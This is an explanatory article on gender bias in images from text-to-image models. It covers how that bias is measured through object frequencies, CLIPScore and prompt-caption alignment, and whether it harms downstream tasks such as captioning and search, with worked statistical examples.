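# How gender bias in generated images affects downstream tasks: prompt-caption alignment and object frequencies

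## What gender bias in generated images is and where the images go next

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's GPT Image and Google's Nano Banana, produce images from written prompts. They learn from huge collections of captioned pictures and pick up patterns in how those pictures show men and women. A request for an engineer usually yields a man. Requests for a man and for a woman doing the same thing often yield different clothes, objects and rooms. Researchers call both tendencies gender bias.

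Gender bias in generated images can cause two kinds of harm. Representational harm lies in the depiction itself, as when images stereotype women or leave them out. Functional harm occurs when a system works worse, or gives wrong output, for one group. An image model can cause functional harm directly, for example by ignoring the word "woman" in a prompt. Other systems may also caption, search, score or learn from the generated images. These later uses are called downstream tasks, and it is much less obvious whether bias in the images causes harm there.

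### How a prompt becomes an image

Most current systems share an outline, as Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad explain in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (2026): a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, and a second network builds an image to fit them. Stable Diffusion, the open model that bias researchers have studied most, works in four steps, which *What the DAAM* (2022) sets out:

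1. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, long lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of the words.
2. The program fills a small grid with random noise. The grid is a compressed version of the image to come.
3. A denoising network estimates which part of the grid is noise and removes some of it, with the prompt's vectors as a guide. It repeats this a few dozen times.
4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full image.

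Other designs differ in the steps between prompt and image. Hunyuan Image 3.0 predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word, and FLUX.2 takes a straighter path from noise to image. With closed systems such as GPT Image, outsiders can study only the prompts and the finished images.

Changing the random noise in step 2 changes the image, even when the prompt stays the same, so a single picture of a male surgeon doesn't prove that the model is biased. Bias is a pattern across many images from one prompt. Researchers can also hold the noise fixed and change one word in the prompt, which makes it easier to see that word's effect.

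A prompt such as "a person cooking" does not specify most details of the image, including the person's gender, their clothes, the stove and the room. The model fills in these details using patterns in its training images.

### Programs that read images

A captioning model does the reverse of a text-to-image model, taking an image and writing a sentence about it. Many captioning models are vision-language models, which take images and text together and can also answer questions about a picture.

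An object detector lists the objects it finds in an image, with a label, position and confidence value for each. It can find only the categories it learned in training. Researchers can use detectors to compute an object frequency disparity, which is the difference between how often an object appears in images of men and in images of women when the prompts are otherwise identical. If aprons appeared in 30 of 100 images for "a woman cooking" and in 10 of 100 for "a man cooking", the disparity would be 20 percentage points.

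CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one vector space, so that a picture and a sentence about it end up close together. It has one network for images and one for text, and its developers trained both on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training pulled the vectors of true pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a grade for captions. Write **c** for the text vector and **v** for the image vector. Then

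cos(**c**, **v**) = (**c** · **v**) / (‖**c**‖ ‖**v**‖)

CLIPScore(**c**, **v**) = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. Some researchers leave the factor out, as *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out, so the same result may appear as 0.30 in one paper and 0.75 in another. The factor also stretches gaps between groups, so a difference of 0.01 in the raw cosine becomes 0.025.

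Hessel and colleagues intended CLIPScore for rating captions of photographs, and on that task it agreed with human ratings better than older measures that need a human-written caption for comparison. Researchers on image generation instead use it to rate how well an image matches a fixed text. CLIPScore makes gender errors of its own, which complicates using it to evaluate generated images.

Prompt-image alignment is how well an image shows what the prompt asked for, as judged by people or by a scoring model such as CLIP. Prompt-caption alignment is how closely a machine-written caption of the image matches the original prompt. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen-Image generated a man in every sampled image for the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation". If a captioner described one of these images as "a man carrying a box", the caption would not match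 the prompt because of the image model's error. A careless captioner could also write the same caption for a correct image, so the prompt-caption score alone doesn't show which model made the error.

### Two directions of bias

*Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) distinguishes two types of gender bias, and one prompt illustrates both.

"A person cooking" is a neutral prompt because it doesn't specify the person's gender. If 100 images generated from it show 75 women and 25 men, the model has context-to-gender bias, meaning that the activity influences which gender appears. Replacing "person" with "man" or "woman" gives two gendered prompts. If the men mostly stand at a grill outdoors and the women mostly at a kitchen counter, the model also has gender-to-context bias, since the gender word influences the surroundings.

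A model can show gender bias in whom it draws without showing it in the surroundings, or the reverse. A model that draws 50 women and 50 men for "a person cooking" may still include grills and aprons more often with one gender than the other. Another model may draw only men for that prompt, yet place women in the same kitchen when the prompt asks for women. Counting men and women would detect the second model's bias but miss the first's.

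The two types of bias also need different experiments. Measuring context-to-gender bias requires only neutral prompts and a way to label the people in the images. To measure gender-to-context bias, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took real image captions containing "person" or "people" and replaced those words with words for women and for men. They generated images from the neutral, female and male versions of each caption using the same starting noise, then looked for differences in objects and layout. They caution that a difference is not always a problem, since a link between women and dresses may be harmless where a link between women and kitchens might not be. Researchers doing any such study therefore have to judge which of the differences they measure matter.

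### How unequal the shares are

Most studies of context-to-gender bias count men and women in pictures of occupations. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and labelled them with DeepFace, a face-analysis program. DeepFace classified 76.4% of the images as male. The share was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for version 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for SD 3 Medium, so it did not fall steadily with newer versions. In the US workforce figures the study uses, the average share of women across the same 20 occupations is almost exactly half.

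Gupta and Brown count ten of the occupations as historically female, but even for those, 57.6% of the images showed men. The share falls to about 54% without "cleaner", which is 46% female by their own estimate and which the models drew as a man in 80% to 92% of images.

These are open models, and the newest of the four dates from 2024. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial systems in the summer of 2025 with 75 prompts, each describing a person at work in a different profession. Men appeared in 61.0% of the 965 images. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose tool wrote the prompts and scored the pictures, though a human rater agreed with the tool on 135 of 140 images. The results by type of profession look like this next to US labour data:

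| Profession in the prompt | Men in the images | Men in the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes. The top row fits that conclusion, but the bottom row doesn't, because the images there contain slightly more men than the jobs do (a gap too small to distinguish from chance). A general tilt towards men, strongest where no stereotype applies, seems to describe the whole table better, and it also fits the Stable Diffusion results.

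The overall share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. This share is a poor guide to what a model will draw for a particular prompt, because opposite skews can cancel out. Gen-4 drew men for 96% of the stereotypically male professions and 4% of the stereotypically female ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas had a similar overall share, 48.6%, but a much smaller gap, drawing men for 64.0% of the stereotypically male professions and 37.5% of the stereotypically female ones.

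The bias does not always favour men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used four prompts that named no occupation, such as "a person" and "someone", 400 times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women in 93.7% of images, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 70.6%. The OpenAI model's results varied widely with the wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone".

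Evidence on the latest systems is less complete. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt was just the occupation's name. Most of the 11 are jobs that women mainly hold. Dai and colleagues found clear stereotypes in GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, with average ratings above 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. But they had picked scenes that already produced stereotypes in another model, and the scenes cover race, religion and profession as well as gender. The ratings show that newer models share many of the older defaults, but they don't measure the proportions of men and women in ordinary use.

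### What two perceived genders leave out

All of these shares are based on perceived gender, which is the label an annotator or a program assigns to a depicted person from appearance. Some researchers use a face classifier, as Gupta and Brown did. Others ask a vision-language model, or have CLIP compare the picture with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and take the closer match. The choice is nearly always between two labels. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers, 32 of them on gender, and found only six that went beyond two genders.

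A generated person has no gender identity, so a gender label is only a guess at what a viewer would see. That may be good enough for counting stereotypes, because viewers respond to appearance too. But DeepFace has only two labels, so it must classify an androgynous figure as a man or a woman. A model that never depicts a recognisably non-binary person can also score perfect parity, although leaving a group out entirely is a representational harm. Wan and colleagues also report the objections that appearance should not decide gender and that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people.

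The same restriction applies to measurements of objects and alignment. An experiment that replaces "person" with "man" and "woman" compares the images generated for those two words. It doesn't measure how often the model fails to depict a non-binary person when prompted, or which objects appear around that person in the image.

### Where the images go next

Researchers can measure bias intrinsically by looking inside a model, for instance by comparing its vectors for "man" and "woman". They can also measure it extrinsically by comparing performance on a task across groups. Generated images reach such tasks in three ways.

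**Captioning and scoring.** Another system takes the generated image and produces a caption, a score or a decision. A website may need a description for blind visitors, and a search engine may rank the image against a query. Safety filters also work this way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the company checks each finished image against its policies before the user sees it. Bias can come from both the image's contents and the second system's own errors. This route is the easiest to test because the effect appears in the output for each image.

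Generated images may end up in training data because developers add them on purpose or collect them from the web without knowing where they came from. If most aprons in the training set appear on women, a captioner trained on it could learn to treat an apron as evidence that the wearer is a woman, and then mislabel a man who wears one. To detect this effect, researchers have to train a model on the images and compare it with one trained on other data, because the effect can't be seen in any single image.

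In a chain of models, each model's output becomes the next one's input. An assistant might generate an illustration, have a vision-language model describe it, and give that description to a language model that writes the accompanying story. How far a bias travels depends on which details each model passes on. The description "a woman in an apron at a kitchen counter" passes the apron and the counter on to the language model, while "a woman cooking" omits both.

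## Why researchers test bias on downstream tasks

A count of men, women or aprons shows how generated images differ. It doesn't show that anybody is worse off. Researchers who run the images through a second system want evidence on that point, and their argument has four steps:

1. The images differ by gender, either in who appears or in what surrounds them.
2. Another system reads the images and produces a caption, a tag, a score or a ranking.
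3. That output is less accurate, or more stereotyped, for images of one gender.
4. Someone who relies on the output loses by it.

Step 1 has by far the most evidence. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 2.3 million images that five models produced from 3,217 neutral prompts. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with people, and men mostly in technical or physical work. Studies of objects provide further evidence.

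Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that automatic image tags help people search and group their photos. The tags also supply alt text, the written description that screen readers read aloud to blind people.

Steps 3 and 4 might happen in image search, for example. Suppose a stock-image site has equal numbers of generated images of male and female doctors, but its tagger labels many of the women "nurse". A search for "doctor" then returns mostly men, and a designer who needs a female doctor may conclude that the site has none. Katzman and colleagues recount how researchers found taggers labeling female doctors in photographs as nurses, and female snowboarders as men.

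Automatic image descriptions for blind users can get a person's gender right but leave out what the person is doing. If a generated picture shows a woman repairing a car, the description "a man repairing a car" is wrong, and a blind reader can't check it by looking. "A woman standing next to a car" is true but omits the repair, which is the main activity in the picture. A test that checks only the gender word would miss that omission.

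Both examples are hypothetical. Evidence for step 3 must come from comparing the second system's output with what the images show, separately for men and women, while step 4 requires evidence about people.

The argument for testing bias on downstream tasks also requires deciding who is harmed. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) separates the people in a picture from the people who receive its caption. A generated picture shows no real person, so only the people who receive the caption can be harmed directly. Researchers compare captioning errors by the perceived gender of the depicted figure, but the blind person who reads a wrong caption may be a man or a woman. A captioner that makes more mistakes on images of women therefore doesn't necessarily serve women worse. It would if women request more images of women than men do, or read more captions of them, but captioning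 tests don't measure that.

Few experiments reach step 4. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, showed 600 people a mock page of photo-search results that contained errors. Some participants saw women wrongly labelled as appearing with an oven. Others saw the same error on men, or a neutral error such as a woman wrongly labelled with a bowl. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs about women and attitudes towards them, and how participants tagged and captioned new pictures. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

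The experiment showed people photographs rather than generated images, in one brief exposure, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the real effects are too slow and diffuse for such an experiment to detect. They also tested for changes in people's views and behaviour towards women, not for the more ordinary problem of failing to find the right picture. Still, the stereotyped search results did not measurably change what people thought, so the claim that such results do needs other evidence.

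### Representational and functional harm

Katzman and colleagues describe representational harm as portraying some social groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. They stress that it affects all members of the group rather than a particular person.

The established category closest to functional harm is quality-of-service harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022) defines it as a system performing disproportionately badly for certain groups of people. One of its examples is speech recognition with a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The people affected may feel shut out, have to work harder to get the same result, or lose the benefit of the system altogether. *Back to the Communities* (2025) applies these categories to text-to-image models. Some researchers already look for functional harm in the images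 themselves. Wan and colleagues list studies that define gender bias as a tendency to produce better-quality images for one gender.

A skewed count of men and women doesn't establish functional harm, because there is no correct count to compare it with. Suppose a model draws 80 men and 20 women for "a person fixing a car", and a captioner then describes all 100 images correctly. The captioner works equally well for both genders despite the skew. Now suppose the model draws 50 of each, and the captioner mistakes ten of the women for men but only one of the men for a woman. Its error rate is 20% for images of women and 2% for images of men, even though the count is balanced.

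Two standard definitions of fairness make the same distinction. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, set them out for any yes-or-no prediction. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that a tagger applies the tag "doctor", Y = 1 that the picture really shows a doctor, and Z the perceived gender of the figure. Then

Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = woman) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = man)

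Equality of opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = woman, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = man, Y = 1)

Demographic parity requires the tagger to use "doctor" equally often for women and men. Even a flawless tagger will fail that requirement if the collection shows a larger share of the men as doctors. Equality of opportunity applies only to pictures that show doctors, and requires the tagger to label the women as doctors as often as the men. A gap there means the tagger misses doctors of one gender more often, which may be a functional harm.

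For a neutral prompt such as "a doctor", no single image has the wrong gender. Skewed defaults can still cause problems for users, for instance when someone who wants an image of a female mechanic has to rewrite the prompt and try again. To show such problems, researchers would have to study what users ask for and how often they get it.

The two harms can also occur together. When a captioner describes a female doctor as a nurse, the caption is wrong and repeats a stereotype.

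### Do internal associations predict what a model does?

The case for task-based tests owes a lot to research on language models, where many researchers had assumed that a biased representation leads to biased behaviour. Their usual intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether one set of words lies closer to male words than another set does. Let X be words about careers, Y words about family, A male words and B female words. For any single word w,

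s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the test statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum of s over Y. A positive result means that career words lean towards the male words more than family words do. Researchers divide by the standard deviation to get an effect size.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias measured in word vectors predicts bias in the systems that use them. They trained word vectors with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and used them in several systems. One system resolved English pronouns, such as whether "she" refers to the nurse or the farmer. Others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. For each system, the researchers measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall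 (the share of true cases it finds).

The researchers then increased and decreased the bias using two methods. One removed stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text. The other moved word vectors closer together or further apart after training. If WEAT reliably predicted downstream bias, a higher score would go with a wider gap in the task.

WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with downstream bias across the experiments. Pronoun resolution came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but no significant correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation between WEAT scores and the recall gap was positive when the researchers altered the vectors and negative when they altered the training text. The pronoun result particularly weakens the case for WEAT, because the score and the task both rely on career words and should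 therefore match about as well as any metric and task could.

In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) use the example of a system that filters job applications to explain why testing bias on downstream tasks matters. The harm is obvious if the system selects qualified men more often than qualified women, but it is unclear what harm, if any, follows from male names being closer to "career" in its vector space.

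Orgad and Belinkov tested several versions of a model that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The versions were trained on the original data, on data rebalanced by gender in one of two ways, or on data with words like "he" and "she" removed. The intrinsic measure was how easily gender could be recovered from the model's internal representations, and the extrinsic measure was a gap between men and women in the predictions. In an earlier result that they reproduced, both measures used the same biographies, and r² was 0.567, meaning that one measure accounted for more than half of the variation in the other. They then computed the intrinsic measure on WinoBias, a set of test sentences about occupations and pronouns. With the same models and task, r² dropped to 0.025.

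That result shows only that one internal measure worked on text from the task but not on other text, so it doesn't show that internal measures are worthless.

Later research has produced much stronger correlations. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) blame the earlier failures partly on mismatched measures. They measured bias throughout as how much more often a model picks a given occupation when the sentence contains "he" rather than "she". They calculated this first from the probabilities the model gave to each answer, then from its replies to multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces a different internal score. In two Gemma 2 models, it correlated positively with every behavioural measure tried.

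But the amount of bias can change a lot even when the correlation is 0.94. In Sivakumar and colleagues' results for Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the model answered prompts, although the occupations kept their order and direction. The two measurements were also very similar, since both came from testing the same model on the same kind of sentence.

Recent models can show a strong association that has little effect on their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, which carry information about social class rather than gender. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames a probability of "high status" 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but its scores for otherwise identical applicants hardly differed. Llama 4 Maverick had one of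 the weakest associations, yet it was the only model with a detectable overall effect on decisions, and that effect was very small. Across the eight models, the correlation between association strength and effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63), though eight models are too few to estimate it precisely.

Internal scores seem to predict a model's behaviour best when they come close to measuring that behaviour directly, so they are little help to someone who wants to avoid testing the task itself. This applies to generated images only by analogy, because an image is already an output. Object frequencies fit well into Orgad and Belinkov's category of measures that track how gender changes a model's output without reference to a correct answer. They are closer to behaviour than WEAT is, but that doesn't show that they predict the errors of a captioner or a search engine.

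### What the CLIP study correlates

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the sceptics. The study covers 131 image models of the CLIP type.

Their intrinsic measure resembles WEAT but concerns pleasantness. In the gender test, a positive effect size means that women lie closer to pleasant words or pictures than men do, as they expected from earlier research on human associations. Their downstream measure is overall performance on VTAB+, a collection of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks with images ranging from everyday objects to retinal photographs.

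For gender, the correlation between a model's association of women with pleasantness and its general skill was also negative, at −0.51 when images of people were compared with pleasant and unpleasant words and −0.27 when everything was text. Better models tended to associate pleasantness less with women and more with men. Ghate and colleagues did not measure whether models performed differently on images of women and images of men.

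The strong positive correlations, between 0.44 and 0.82, came from tests that didn't involve people. Models that associated flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects, or musical instruments more strongly than weapons, tended to perform better. That may only mean that capable models learn common human associations well. The choice of training data also had a large influence on the intrinsic scores, so it could explain both the associations and the performance. The study is good evidence that selecting models for accuracy won't remove their associations, but it doesn't show whether those associations make a model work worse for women.

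### Objections to relying on task tests

Some researchers would say that downstream tests are unnecessary, because a stereotyped picture does harm even if no other system uses it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a language system's output reproduces a harmful social hierarchy, it entrenches that hierarchy at the moment of generation, whatever happens later. When Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, asked about possible harms from generated images of non-cisgender people, respondents named representational harms, which come from the depiction itself, far more often than lost opportunities or resources.

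In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, 100 people rated how harmful search errors were, from 0 (not at all) to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points more harmful than neutral errors. For men the difference was 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero.

The objection is right, and it limits what a downstream test can show. A model can do well on the test and still cause representational harm. For example, if a model puts every woman in a kitchen, a perfect captioner will describe the kitchens accurately, and the test will not detect a problem.

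Not every difference counts as harm, either. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) counts only unjust stereotypes about people or groups. Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans about 80 everyday objects. Only 13 of the objects struck more than half of those asked as gender stereotypes, such as handbags for women and ties for men. Nobody saw a stereotype in keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated their link with men as one. Even the harm ratings need judgement. In a larger experiment, men tended to rate a system's mistake as worse when it wrongly labelled a man, rather than a woman, as wearing something like lipstick. The researchers suggest that anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people may explain this, and would give such ratings less weight.

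The downstream model may also be a source of the measured bias. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) ran generated portraits of 146 professions through a captioning model and a model that answers questions about pictures. Among the outputs that mentioned gender, women made up about 30% for both models. However, 98% of the captions contained a gendered word, compared with 46% of the answers to a question about the person's appearance. Because the images were the same, this difference came from the models and how the researchers used them. The agreement on 30% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the two models shared some training data. Luccioni and colleagues therefore do not treat captions as the truth about an image. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which uses machine-written captions of web photographs, it is similarly hard to separate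 bias in the photographs from bias in the captioning model.

The error affects a blind reader the same way whether it came from the image generator or the captioner, but anyone trying to fix it needs to know which model caused it. To find out, researchers can have people label the generated images, run several captioners on the same images, or test the captioner on photographs whose contents they already know.

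The result may also depend on the researcher's choice of task and data. Orgad and Belinkov measured how the share of women in each occupation's training data correlated with their occupation model's gap in precision between women and men. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.89 for the same model when they cut the test set down to equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

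Their remedy is to hold either the dataset or the measure fixed while varying the other, and to justify each measure by the harm it should detect. In the job filter, overlooking qualified women is worse than letting through a few unqualified men, so recall matters most. The choice is different for alt text, where a wrong gender word may matter a lot in a news picture of a named person but very little in a decorative image of a crowd. In the crowd image, a missing action or object could matter more to the reader.

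## How often objects appear with men and with women

Researchers measure gender-to-context bias mainly by counting objects. Most of them follow the same steps:

1. They write prompts that differ only in the gender word, such as "a man holding an umbrella" and "a woman holding an umbrella".
2. They generate many images from each prompt. Some give both prompts the same starting noise.
3. They have people or an object detector record which objects each image contains.
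4. They compare how often each object appears in the images of men and in the images of women.

The last step causes the most trouble, because there are several ways to express the gap between two frequencies and some of them mislead.

### A worked example

In this example with invented counts, a researcher generates 500 images of men and 500 of women from matched prompts, then uses a detector to look for ties.

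| | Tie | No tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of men | 60 | 440 | 12% |
| Images of women | 5 | 495 | 1% |

For ties, the object frequency disparity is 12% − 1% = 11 percentage points. The ratio is 12% / 1% = 12, so ties are twelve times as common with men. If a chair appeared in 61% of the images of men and 50% of the images of women, the disparity would again be 11 points, but the ratio would be only about 1.2. The disparity measures how much the two sets of images differ, while the ratio measures how strongly an object indicates the person's gender, which matters if a captioner might learn to guess gender from a tie.

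A significance test checks whether the gap could be chance. If the gender word made no difference, the 65 ties should split about evenly, 32.5 to each side. The chi-square statistic compares the observed counts with these expected ones:

χ² = (60 − 32.5)²/32.5 + (5 − 32.5)²/32.5 + (440 − 467.5)²/467.5 + (495 − 467.5)²/467.5 ≈ 49.8

That corresponds to a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹², the probability of a disparity at least this large if the word had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the disparity is about 8 to 14 points.

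A tiny p-value doesn't necessarily mean a huge gap, because the p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, which depends on the number of images. If the researcher had made only 100 images of each gender and found 12 ties in one set and 1 in the other, the disparity and the ratio would be the same, but χ² would fall to about 10 and the p-value would rise to about 0.002, nearly a billion times larger. One measure of size that doesn't grow with the sample is V = √(χ²/n), where n is the total number of images. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.22 in both versions of the example.

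Gupta and Brown report V and confidence intervals alongside p-values in their study of occupations. The share of men was four percentage points higher in their SDXL images than in their Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. With 2,000 images from each model, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but V is only 0.050. They also correct for running ten tests. Object studies need such a correction even more, since a researcher who tests 60 objects at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 can expect about three to pass by chance.

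The chi-square test treats every image as independent, but a single prompt describing a wedding may supply most of the ties. Adding prompts helps with this, but adding images per prompt doesn't. The detector also makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of all ties regardless of the wearer, the counts fall to 48 and 4, which leaves the ratio at 12 but shrinks the disparity to 8.8 points. If it misses ties mainly on women, it can create a disparity that isn't in the images.

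### Ties, handbags and a misused p-value

Mannering (2023), in *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*, used deliberately vague prompts, such as "a woman holding an item", to find out which objects a model would supply by itself. Fifty templates, each filled with "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", gave 200 prompts. Mannering generated five images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and five with DALL-E mini, a small open model, and ran a detector called YOLOv3 on all of them. These are some of the counts:

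| Object | Stable Diffusion, male prompts | Stable Diffusion, female prompts | DALL-E mini, male prompts | DALL-E mini, female prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 38 | 5 | 33 | 5 |
| Backpack | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Handbag | 7 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

For Stable Diffusion, Mannering lists ties, backpacks and trucks among the objects more common with male prompts, and handbags, bowls and cups among those more common with female prompts. The differences for ties and handbags are convincing, but the difference for trucks is not. The five trucks split 4 to 1, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 38% of the time if trucks were equally likely with either gender. The corresponding figures are 34% for backpacks, 18% for cups and 15% for bowls.

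Mannering then ran a chi-square test across all the objects and used its p-value as a measure of bias, with a higher value meaning less bias. The p-value was 0.000009 for Stable Diffusion and 0.04172 for DALL-E mini, so DALL-E mini seemed less biased. Mannering suggests OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias in DALL-E may explain this, but DALL-E mini is not an OpenAI model.

Mannering also offers a much better explanation, which is that the detector found fewer objects in DALL-E mini's images, many of which were too ambiguous to recognise. The published counts add up to about 460 objects other than people for Stable Diffusion and about 160 for DALL-E mini. As in the worked example, fewer detections raise the p-value for a gap of any given size. The tie counts are almost the same for both models. As a share of all detected objects, the gap in ties is wider in DALL-E mini, with 34% for male prompts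 and 8% for female ones, compared with 16% and 2% in Stable Diffusion.

### A score for differences in clothing

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, measured clothing and wanted a single number for comparing models. They combined "a man" and "a woman" with 16 situations taken from photo captions, such as "riding a horse" and "sitting at a table". Then they had people check the images for 15 items, including boots, jeans, dresses and ties. Three annotators judged each item and the majority decided. Write f(woman, j) for the share of images of women that contain item j, and f(man, j) for the same share among images of men. Then

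v(j) = f(woman, j) − f(man, j)

GEP = (|v(1)| + |v(2)| + … + |v(15)|) / 15

GEP (gender presentation differences) is the average disparity across the 15 items. It ignores direction, so extra dresses on women can't cancel extra ties on men. A score of 0 means every item appears equally often with men and with women.

Zhang and colleagues ran the measurement once with prompts that didn't mention clothing and once with prompts that named an item of clothing, such as "a man in boots standing on a skateboard". They also report CLIPScore, on a scale where typical values are in the twenties.

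| Model | GEP, no item named | CLIPScore | GEP, item named | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 23.5 | 0.18 | 23.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 26.3 | 0.12 | 29.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 26.5 | 0.14 | 27.5 |

When prompts named no item, CogView2 looked the least biased. It also had the lowest CLIPScore, and annotators found the average item in only 6% of its images, compared with 9% or more for the other models. A model that draws few recognisable clothes can't show much difference in clothing between men and women. When prompts named an item, CogView2 had the highest GEP of the three, drawing the requested dress on 65% of women but only 1% of men. A low disparity is therefore reassuring only if the model draws what the prompt describes, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting GEP together with a measure of prompt-image alignment.

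Naming an item in the prompt widened the gap between how often it appeared with men and with women, for most items in every model. DALL-E 2 followed these prompts best, yet when prompted for a dress, it drew one on 99% of women and 11% of men. Stable Diffusion drew requested ties more often on men than on women, by 35 percentage points.

The scores for prompts that don't name items are less reliable than they appear because they are based on only 80 images of each gender per model. GEP ignores which gender an item appears with more often, so random differences raise the score instead of cancelling out. With that few images, a model that put each item on 10% of women and 10% of men would still score nearly 0.04 on average. The scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07 are too close to that level to rank the models with much confidence.

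Jeans appeared more often on women in DALL-E 2's images (31% of women and 21% of men) but more often on men in Stable Diffusion's (20% of men and 11% of women). Zhang and colleagues suspect differences in the training data, but each comparison used 80 images of women and 80 of men, so chance could produce either gap. The gaps for dresses are far too large to be due to chance.

Paying annotators for every new model is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute. CLIP similarity, even with a correction, didn't rank the six scores in the table correctly, partly because it gave women in jeans higher values than men in jeans. Three images of women in jeans and one without got about the same value as four images of men in jeans. Small classifiers trained on CLIP's vectors for sentences that do and don't mention each item reproduced the ranking exactly, though ranking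 only six scores is an easy test.

### Counting everything in the picture

A fixed list of 15 garments would miss other differences, such as salads appearing more often with women, so Wu and colleagues counted whatever objects their software could find in images from Stable Diffusion. They generated about 234,000 images with each of three versions (1.4, 2.0 and 2.1). The prompts came from four collections of captions and a set of sentences about professions written by ChatGPT. Each prompt had neutral, female and male versions, so the researchers could also see whether the neutral images were more like the female or the male ones. To find the objects, one program suggested names for those in an image, another located them, and a third traced their outlines.

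For each object o they calculated a bias score:

BS(o) = C(o, men) / [C(o, men) + (N(men) / N(women)) × C(o, women)]

C is the number of times the object appears in images from the male or female prompts, and N is the number of prompts in each set. Because Wu and colleagues used equal numbers of male and female prompts, the score is the share of an object's appearances that come with men. A score of 0.5 means no difference, 1 means the object appeared only with men, and 0 means only with women. In the worked example, 60 ties with men and 5 with women would give a score of 60/65 = 0.92.

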